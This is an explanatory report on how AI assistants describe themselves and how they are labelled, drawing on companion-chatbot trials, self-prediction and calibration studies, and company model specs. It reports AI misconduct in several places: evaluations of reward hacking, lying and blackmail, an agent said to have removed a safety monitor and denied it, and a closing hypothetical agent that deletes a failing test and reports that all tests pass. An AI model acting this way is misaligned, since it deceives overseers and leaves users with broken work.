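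The reliance score in this trial covers how far people followed the AI's advice, made use of what it told them and wished they could bring it their problems outside the scheduled conversations. Participants reported this themselves, and the trial did not assess whether the advice was right.

At first, people found the friendly model 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but after twenty sessions over a month, the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and it grew faster with the friendly model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which wanting something can separate from liking it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for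 every 11 if they also discuss emotional topics. The pattern describes a trend in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

Attachment and the view of the AI as a friend peaked when friendliness was set to half its maximum strength. The strongest version put people off, perhaps because claims of lived experience sound absurd from a machine. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28, not far below that peak. The trial did not isolate the effect of each trait, because the vector changed them all together. Developers would need a different experiment to test the effect of keeping the humour but dropping the claims of lived experience.

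The friendly model neither improved nor harmed people's emotional and social health over the month, though it briefly lifted their mood after each conversation. Another 1,506 people talked to the AI only once, and a month later those who had used the friendly version showed no greater wish for AI companionship than the others. One friendly conversation seems to have little lasting effect, which is a reason for caution about any single-session result on AI companions, whether it shows benefit or harm.

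### A year with a companion

Studies of companion users lack random assignment because the users chose the product themselves, but they are more realistic. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked users to describe their relationship with the chatbots in their own words. Of the 331 who still used chatbots, 43.8% had described them as a tool, assistant or system in the first survey, and 40.5% did so in the second. The share who described a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%. Many people gave more than one description. Even on a platform known for companionship, the product's image does not determine what users think they are using.

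People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and this sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues trace the link mainly to time spent with other people in person, which was lower among heavier users. The effects are very small, at about two or three hundredths of a standard deviation along each path. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so chatbot use may have reduced time with friends, or people who had lost touch with their friends could equally have turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return for the second survey, and those who had become happiest or unhappiest may have been the most likely to drop out.

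Suh and colleagues followed 114 adults from an earlier five-week experiment, which had increased attachment to AI among people assigned to use it for social and emotional purposes but had not measurably increased dependency. A year later, problematic use was higher among those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or getting things done. Using AI to handle feelings and difficulties explained most of this link, and how often people used it explained much less.

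Even among people who had wanted a practical tool, problems appeared in those whose use became emotional. But the scale for problematic use includes questions about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the link comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice. The study also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so it doesn't show which came first.

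### Attachment, addiction and the case for tools

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. The studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but none established true attachment or a distinct addiction. Researchers and journalists readily call such users attached or addicted, whereas the review applied strict definitions. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, uses as a secure base for exploring the world and misses when they are apart. Addiction requires a loss of control, or use that crowds out other priorities or continues despite harm.

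The lack of proof of addiction does not rule it out, because most of the studies did not measure everything the definitions require. They also covered anything from care robots to modern chatbots. The review was less systematic than it could have been. The reviewers rebuilt the list of studies because the logs of the original search did not survive, and they do not claim the list is complete. The review includes no literature after 2025. Kirk and colleagues' trial does show a rise in distress at separation, but that is only one of the four signs of attachment.

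*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues, against the review, that companions do work as attachment figures. It cites an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it cites, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. Relief from loneliness is a benefit that a plainer assistant might not provide. But people can get relief from something without being attached to it, so these experiments do not answer the review's objection.

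Some psychologists and computer scientists would rather discourage the bond, whatever it is called. In *Tool or Companion?*, published in *JMIR Mental Health*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that conversational AI should serve primarily as a tool that supports human relationships and care, not as a replacement for them. In their account, warmth and personality encourage people to treat a system as a social being and confide in it, although it cannot do the same or answer for what it says. Because training rewards agreeable replies, they say, the system tends to confirm what the user already believes, including delusions, and the user keeps coming back.

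The trials support the first part of this argument better than the last. People do see a relationship-seeking model as a friend and feel more attached to it, and they find a model without that manner just as helpful. But using the colder model for a month did not make people healthier. The danger of having delusions confirmed concerns vulnerable people, and a trial in the general population includes few of them, if any. A tool label alone would not break the loop that Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe, since a model can agree with a delusion just as readily in an impersonal voice. Their proposal is best read as a case for changing how systems behave, with the word "tool" as a summary of the change.

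### What case reports can and cannot show

Much of the public concern comes from individual cases. Shi and colleagues cite US Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, the chatbot presented itself as a friend who knew him better than his own brother did. This is self-description in the strictest sense, because the product was a general assistant and the role of confidant appeared in the conversation itself.

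*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by people who considered themselves addicted to chatbots. Some were absorbed in role-play and some in a companion, but others could not stop asking questions. A study that recruited only users of companion apps would miss that last group. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harm in relationships with AI companions, one man repeatedly asked a chatbot called "Psychologist", a name that implies expertise, what to do about a girl he liked. Another participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to confide in.

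One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. It can also suggest how harm develops, and so what a trial should measure. It cannot show how common the harm is, because people report dramatic cases, and many who are quietly harmed or helped never report anything.

Researchers also cannot tell from a case what would have happened otherwise. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them would have a crisis in a given month anyway. Even if the chatbot has no effect, a thousand users will have a crisis that month, and some of their conversations will seem to implicate it. The number of cases would be much the same if the chatbot made some crises worse and prevented others. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions, but they cannot ethically give people a version they expect to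 endanger someone.

Surveys record what users think an assistant is, but almost never what it told them about itself. A case with a full transcript preserves the assistant's exact words.

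## Tests of whether models describe themselves accurately

An assistant's self-description can help users only if it is true. Suppose the assistant that summarised the supply contract also tells the owner, "I won't agree with you just to please you." That is a claim about the model's character, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations. "I can summarise contracts reliably" is a claim about its abilities, and "I'm 70% sure that the notice period is 30 days" is a claim about how reliable one answer is. Researchers have tested all three kinds of claim, and models do worst on character. Unlike in most of the experiments so far, the models in these tests describe themselves, but they are answering researchers, and no users read the answers.

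### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how accurately models describe their own character. It compares how models behaved in nine evaluations with the same models' predictions of the results. Seven of the evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to a user's pushback, factual knowledge, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The other two used the same set of airline customer-service tasks to measure how often the model broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. The study tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model was run both with and without reasoning before answering, which made twelve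 entries in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model must predict this rate for each subject.

Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 when there is no linear relationship. If a model gives in on 10% of history questions, 20% of law questions and 30% of medical questions, but predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, r is 1 even though every prediction is far too low. The correlation therefore shows whether a model predicts higher rates where it fails more often, and the researchers measured the size of the errors separately. A model that makes the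 same prediction for every condition scores zero.

When asked how often out of 100 times it would drop a correct answer under pushback, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 for every subject. It did drop correct answers, and more often in some subjects than in others. When researchers showed it the actual questions and objections, the correlation between its predicted and actual rates rose to +0.20. The average rate for other models, which uses no data from Llama, correlated better with Llama's actual rates, at +0.37. Someone who wanted to know whether this assistant gives in more easily on law than on arithmetic would do better to look at other assistants' records than to ask it.

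### The question about AI agents in general

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. For example, it may have learned from its training text that AI assistants tend to give in on law questions, and repeat this in the first person. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and gave it the same information. If a model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general do.

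| Whose answers, about whom | Given only a description of the situation | Shown the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance, so the generic question isn't clearly better. But the interval around the difference is consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.03 for the question about the model itself. The +0.35 is weaker evidence against the models' self-descriptions than it seems, because averaging many models' answers cancels out their individual quirks. In a fairer comparison, which took one model's answers at a time, the answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

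None of this would mean much if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. On factual knowledge they nearly do, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On the airline-policy tasks about 97% was, yet even with the items in view the self-predictions there reached only +0.11. (That figure is shaky, because the tasks had just seven conditions and the model saw only the start of a long interaction.)

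More information improved predictions, but an outside analyst predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did. Given a record of its own past behaviour, a model scored +0.19 when predicting the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, as the outside analyst, scored +0.28 using the same record.

Frontier models did not describe themselves significantly better than smaller ones. The interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement, and some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. They may also have recognised that they were being tested, which the study could not detect. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), an earlier paper, similarly found that models gave stable answers to personality questionnaires, but the traits they reported did not consistently predict their behaviour.

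### The flattering shift

The one reliable effect of the word "you" was that models made more favorable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they planned.

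They recommend asking models about agents in general when nobody can measure the behaviour directly. Across all nine evaluations, this reduces the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it doesn't make the typical prediction more accurate. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points when models were asked about themselves and 27 when they were asked about agents in general. For exploiting a flawed scoring rule, models' estimates were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general.

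A follow-up on the six smaller models suggests why the two questions produce different answers. Models answered exactly 0 about 72% of the time when asked about themselves, compared with 49% when asked about AI agents. They seemed to treat "would you" as a request for a policy ("I would not") and the generic question as a request for an estimate. "I won't agree with you just to please you" may be such a policy. It could accurately report what the assistant's maker wants but poorly predict how the assistant will respond when the owner says, "I thought the notice period was 30 days."

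### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could learn to describe its character. They fine-tuned four models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) using records of each model's own behaviour, which showed how often it answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested whether each model could predict its bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses something when that requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no".

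On kinds of question left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B. But the training also changed the models' actual bias, by an average of 0.27 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma. A model that learns it says "yes" 83 times in 100 may say it 70 times after training, and retraining it on the new figure could change the rate again.

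Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the tuned Llama partly describes how it behaved before tuning. Their figures fit this better for another model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions matched its old behaviour at 0.95 and its new behaviour at 0.85. But Llama's predictions matched its old behaviour at 0.74 and its new behaviour at 0.93.

What the models learned also did not carry over consistently to the evaluations in the main study. In a separate attempt, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its reports about its general behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

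Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat accuracy as consistency between what a model says about itself and what it does. They point out that developers can train a model either to describe its behavior correctly or to behave as it says it does.

### Reports about a single response

Models describe themselves more accurately when asked about one response than about a general tendency. *Looking Inward* (2024) defined introspection as access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive from the training data alone. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have special access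 to their own behaviour, though the skill doesn't transfer easily across tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed and cites a study in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

The best results come from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint, such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen on examples of these outcomes and tested it on new ones. The copy predicted the exact outcome 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. Qwen without this training was right 9% of the time, largely because it rarely predicted that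 removing the hint would change the answer.

The same pattern held on the harder task of predicting how Qwen's output would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. The trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for the trained Llama and 5% for the untrained Qwen.

This result is limited evidence of self-knowledge for two reasons. First, the trained copy explains the original Qwen rather than itself, so Li and colleagues avoid the problem that training changes the model being explained. Second, the advantage may come more from being similar to the explained model than from being the same model. When the team trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77 and 76 out of 100), while a much larger Llama did somewhat worse.

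Still, users could act on this kind of self-description. When the owner says "I think the notice period is 30 days", the remark works much like a hint, and an assistant with this training might be able to add that the remark had changed its answer. Li and colleagues did not test this with users, and they warn that accurate self-reports could also lead people to overestimate how trustworthy a model is.

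Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why a model would report on one response better than on its own habits. They suggest that the computation that produces a response already contains the relevant information, so training only has to connect it to the model's words. But no single computation contains how often the model does something across hundreds of situations. They also propose ways to test this hypothesis.

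### Predicting success on a task

Models' claims about their abilities usually contain some information, but they are far too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't.

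The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became choosier as their failures accumulated, and their earnings rose. Others kept accepting nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted about half the contracts, the ideal rate, but its stated chance of success fell much less, so its decisions became more cautious than its self-description.

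Later models attempting harder tasks show larger gaps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write fixes for 100 software problems, then had a second copy of each model estimate whether the fixes worked. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, then had it try. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

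| Model and task | Predicted success | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software fixes | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software fixes | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software fixes | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It solved nine of the 87 that Khaitan and colleagues counted, which is impressive mathematically but far fewer than it predicted. This selection somewhat exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because it favours problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated. The model's ranking was still useful. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, though nine successes are too few to estimate the ranking score precisely.

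Smaller models may be less accurate at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared predicted and actual success on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38.

Changing the question can lower these estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 points for fixes that failed. This made its average estimate more realistic but lowered its confidence in good and bad fixes almost equally. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points for working fixes and 18 for failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. The instruction seems to have helped these two models tell working fixes from failed ones, but neither model's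 difference was statistically significant.

None of these studies covered contracts. If the pattern holds there, the owner should discount "I can summarise contracts reliably" but might give some weight to "I'm better at summaries than at calculating penalties".

### Confidence in one answer

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between calibration and discrimination in a model's stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

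ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, asking for an answer and a probability that it was right. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Saying "90%" costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors are expensive. Guessing at random and honestly saying "25%" scores 0.1875 on average.

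Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

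The volunteer tied with the best models on Brier score, but made more mistakes and was better at telling which answers were wrong. The tie is possible because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. Someone who is right a fraction q of the time and always states q as their confidence scores q(1 − q). For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right 82.7% of the time, that would be 0.143, and its actual score was 28% lower. For the volunteer, who was right 70.5% of the time, it would be 0.208, and the actual score was about half that.

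Some of the questions had answers that no model could look up or work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to give their answers to these a probability of about 25%, which is reasonable for a guess. This is encouraging, but a wrong notice period in a contract summary is a different kind of error, because the right figure is in the contract and the model has misreported it. A summary also contains dozens of claims, whereas the benchmark has models give a probability for one answer at a time.

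Suppose an assistant could state how sure it was of each line of a summary, and was well calibrated. If it wrote "I'm 70% sure that the notice period is 30 days", there would be a 30% chance of an error. With the same stakes and chance of catching the error as in the earlier example, opening the contract would save 162 minutes on average. A model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite might attach "95% sure" to the same line, and the owner couldn't tell from the number alone whether it came from a well-calibrated model.

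## Arguments for calling a model a tool, an assistant, a collaborator or a companion

Researchers can't test "I'm your collaborator" the way they can test whether an assistant that writes "70% sure" is right 70% of the time, because "collaborator" both describes the system and implies how people should treat it. People who defend different labels also judge them by different standards. Some ask which label is true, some which leads users to rely on the assistant appropriately, and others which users like.

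### Shneiderman's case for "tool"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants designers to stop thinking of machines as teammates. He gives two main reasons in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*.

The first argument against calling a computer a teammate is that the word suggests the computer bears some responsibility, when people bear all of it. A human teammate answers for part of the work, but no legal system holds a computer liable for anything, and Shneiderman expects that to continue. He notes that the US Air Force began to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to make clear who was responsible for them.

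The second argument is that designers who imagine a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases or filling a screen with well-organised information. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators written messages about what it was "seeing", although a photo or video would have given them more detail faster. Shneiderman concludes that designers should build "supertools" and "tele-bots", his terms for powerful devices under human control.

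This advice could help the firm's owner. An assistant modelled on a colleague would describe the supply contract in friendly paragraphs, whereas a supertool might show clause 9 next to the summary and highlight the notice period in each, so the owner would see that the two figures, 30 and 90, don't match.

Shneiderman also criticises the inference that because people respond socially to computers, designers should make computers social. A different design, he argues, might work better. He calls this inference "Nass's fallacy", after the researcher whose team studied computers as teammates in the 1990s, and quotes a later paper in which Nass and Victoria Groom wrote that robots "fail as teammates".

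In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) extends his objection to pictures, dismissing images of a human hand shaking a robot's as archaic and misguided. By that standard, a smiling robot displayed on a product conflicts with the words "AI tool" beside it.

The design argument is about what designers build, so framing experiments, which measure how users react to a description, don't test it. He doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates. The interviews with designers at large technology companies fit his concern about responsibility better than his concern about design, because the interviewees worried about who would be responsible for a collaborator's mistakes.

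The responsibility argument should distinguish being legally responsible from feeling responsible. A label does little to change legal responsibility, as Air Canada found when it tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot. If the results from firms with AI on their organisation charts are right, a label has more effect on how responsible people feel, and that feeling is what would lead an owner to open the contract.

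### What OpenAI means by "tool"

The April 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Users should therefore be able to adapt it to their needs, and it should never pursue goals that its instructions don't state or imply. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

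The same restriction applies to broader aims such as benefiting humanity, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's argument for "tool" is thus mainly that the system exists to serve people's purposes and should have no independent agenda, however capable it becomes.

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec several times since then. The table draws on the two 2025 versions, including the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025). For later changes, it draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces those notes.

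| Date | The model's role and people's reliance on it |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Fundamentally a tool", though most of the text calls the model "the assistant" |
| September 2025 | An agent should act within an agreed scope, like a consultant working for a client |
| October 2025 | Still "fundamentally a tool"; a new section discourages isolation and emotional reliance |
| August 2026 | New section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" |
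| October 2026 | "GPT" replaces "the assistant" throughout |

OpenAI attributes the last change to the model's "broader range of uses". Its release note for that update doesn't mention the sentence about a tool. However, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, which people rarely expect tools to do.

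The 2025 versions also use "tool" for a program that the assistant can call, such as a web browser. Calling the assistant itself a tool therefore stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, because the assistant decides which other tools to use.

### Can a tool work for hours on its own?

Calling an AI agent a tool could mislead users, who may infer that it has done only what they told it to do. A person using a drill knows what it will do next, but an agent may work for hours, make hundreds of choices and produce something its user didn't expect. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about an earlier version of the spec, accepts that the model is a tool for now but argues that it won't remain one just because OpenAI says it is.

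*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Ordinary tools, such as drills, do not behave this way. The company also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so a rule against independent goals does not guarantee that a given model has none.

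Shneiderman would reply that automation and human control can both be high. HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his laboratory, presents this idea as the core of his framework. Tong illustrates it with a digital camera, which adjusts for light and movement automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. Shneiderman himself uses a harder case, NASA's Mars rovers. They do a great deal by themselves, hundreds of millions of miles away, but he still regards them as devices that people operate.

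But each rover has a control centre with dozens of operators. A coding agent that works overnight has only one user, who is asleep and may have several other agents running. High human control is possible in principle, and that may be a good reason to build agents differently. When nobody is supervising an agent, though, "tool" describes how Shneiderman thinks people should use it more than how they actually use it.

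"Tool" could also be a statement about authority, as OpenAI mostly uses it. An agent could work for a week and still be a tool in that sense, provided it pursued only its user's purposes. But users don't read the Model Spec. Someone who sees "AI tool" on a product page is likely to take it as a claim about how the product behaves, and to expect it to be predictable.

### "Collaborator" in Anthropic's constitution

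Anthropic sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version uses "AI collaborator" as the general term for Claude's role. The argument is roughly that Claude may work as a tutor, a programmer or a researcher, sometimes with a lot of autonomy and sometimes alongside other AI systems, and that doing this well requires judgement about what people need. On this view, the term should cover many kinds of work and leave room for judgement, which "tool" doesn't.

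Anthropic uses the word "collaborator" despite acknowledging that it can suggest more shared ownership of the work than Claude usually has. Shneiderman makes nearly the same complaint about "teammate". Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee and then lists ways the comparison fails, including that Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a person can.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in more than what they call their models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that the October update widened this gap. OpenAI removed or reduced passages on loving humanity and being curious when it retired most of its style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. It is easier to see why a company would want good character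 in a collaborator than in a tool.

Claude's honesty rules limit what "collaborator" can imply. Claude may take on a persona with another name at a business's request, but it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. (A user who has set up a role-play in which Claude plays a human is not asking sincerely in this sense.) This rule prevents users from mistaking the collaborator for a person, but they could still wrongly expect an AI collaborator to take responsibility for its share of the work.

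Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can reasonably rely on Claude for it. A student who has said they want to learn programming might not endorse that reliance.

This test concerns whether to depend on an assistant at all, which is separate from whether to rely on a particular answer. Suppose the firm's owner decides, after reflection, to let the assistant summarise every contract, believing that one summary in 500 has a serious error. If the true figure is one in 20, the owner has endorsed relying on the assistant but will still miss the notice period. The test only works if the person has accurate information about errors.

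OpenAI now uses a related idea more cautiously. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", such as regret over an angry email, and to mention them. But GPT should not treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. A model would violate this principle if it privately predicted that a user would endorse relying on it and did not disclose its doubts.

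### "Assistant", "support" and other middle terms

One argument for "assistant" is that it allows for more initiative than "tool" without implying that the model is the user's equal. A human assistant uses some judgement but stays within instructions, and the person they work for remains in charge. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own decisions.

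In one experiment, students saw the term "support" in place of "teammate". "Support" implies even less, because it describes what the system contributes without specifying what the system is. "Copilot" makes the hierarchy explicit, at least for users who know that a copilot takes orders from the pilot.

One could object that "assistant" has become too familiar to convey anything. If a phone's alarm clock and an agent that rewrites a company's software are both "assistants", people can't judge from the word how much to check. The term also has a milder form of the flaw that Shneiderman finds in "teammate", since a program can't be held to account as a human assistant can. OpenAI has dropped the term from the Model Spec because its models now do more than it suggested.

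A bland word like "assistant" may still be an advantage. The travel-bot experiments found that ambitious descriptions led to disappointment, and a word that promises little lets users form their opinion from the assistant's actual answers. This suggests that "assistant" is harmless, though it doesn't show that the word helps users.

Bruni and colleagues, who build systems that combine people and machines, find the choice between "tool" and "teammate" useful for generating research but "quite sterile" in practice, because it leaves out features of real systems. They propose "sidekick" as a separate idea, not a point halfway between the other two. A sidekick can be very capable, but someone else is still the main character. An experiment could test whether users would understand the word that way or just find it cute.

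### When company is the purpose

The case for "companion" is that some people use chatbots for company. They may open one in the evening to have someone to talk to, rather than to summarise a document or get an answer they can check. If a label should describe what a product is for, "companion" is accurate for a chatbot used this way, and "tool" would hide its purpose.

A second argument is that people will become attached to a model whatever it is called. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a blog post from inside OpenAI, foresees "a future where people form real emotional connections with ChatGPT", which OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion. A company that acknowledges these bonds has more reason to study them and design for them than one that insists it makes only tools.

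A reader's comment on the blog post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* objects to an instruction, quoted there, that Claude must not let users become attached to it because it "can only serve as an AI assistant". The commenter argues that this is hardest on people who have no other relationships. If Claude politely refuses them closeness, they may not find it elsewhere.

The main objection to "companion" is that the word suggests the model cares about the user, and nobody has shown that a language model does. The *JMIR Mental Health* paper that argued for "tool" made the same objection to warmth in general. A defender can answer that people describe a radio as good company without supposing that it likes them. That seems a fair defence of the word alone, but it no longer holds once the assistant talks about its lonely childhood, because the assistant is then claiming to have feelings and experiences,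 which the label alone did not do.

OpenAI's rules leave some room for companionship. Its October 2025 section, "Respect real-world ties", applies even to people who see the assistant as a type of companion, and no user or developer can override it. But Search Engine Journal reports that the company defines "emotional reliance" as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, so affection for a chatbot alone doesn't meet the definition. OpenAI is stricter for teenagers and wants the model to make clear to them that AI can't replace care from real people.

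A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and has lunch with his daughter on Sundays meets OpenAI's standard, and presumably Anthropic's too. If he starts to skip the lunches, his habit fails OpenAI's standard because the chatbot is replacing a person. Anthropic's test depends on whether he would approve of the change on reflection, and he might sincerely prefer the chatbot. Anthropic also wants Claude to care whether people have other sources of support, so Claude would be expected to bring up the daughter. The standards differ on how far a company should trust a lonely person's judgement of what is good for them, a question that the studies of companion users can't settle.

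### Letting the role vary

Perhaps an assistant does not need a single label. It could be a tool for contracts, a collaborator on an essay and something closer to a companion late at night. Products are already moving in this direction. OpenAI's release notes describe settings that let ChatGPT users choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, and Anthropic chose "collaborator" partly because the term covers many narrower roles.

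This view uses each label where it helps most, but it assumes that people notice when the role changes. Suppose the owner tells the assistant about a bitter quarrel with the supplier, and it responds kindly. Then, in the same conversation, the owner asks how much notice the contract requires. That question calls for a tool, but the owner is still treating the assistant as a confidant. The workshops with qualitative researchers showed that people easily drift between roles even when the label stays the same.

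An assistant could signal the change of role itself, for example by dropping the warm tone and quoting clause 9. Its role would then vary mostly through its voice and stated limits, and the noun used to describe it would matter little.

### An agent that has run overnight

The three standards differ most clearly when the system has done a lot of work unobserved. For example, a developer asks a coding agent one evening to stop her company's billing program from sending duplicate invoices. Overnight, the agent changes 40 files, replaces a software library and deletes an automated test that kept failing. In the morning she reads its report, "We fixed it. All tests pass." The remaining tests do pass, but the deleted one checked that refunds go to the right customer.

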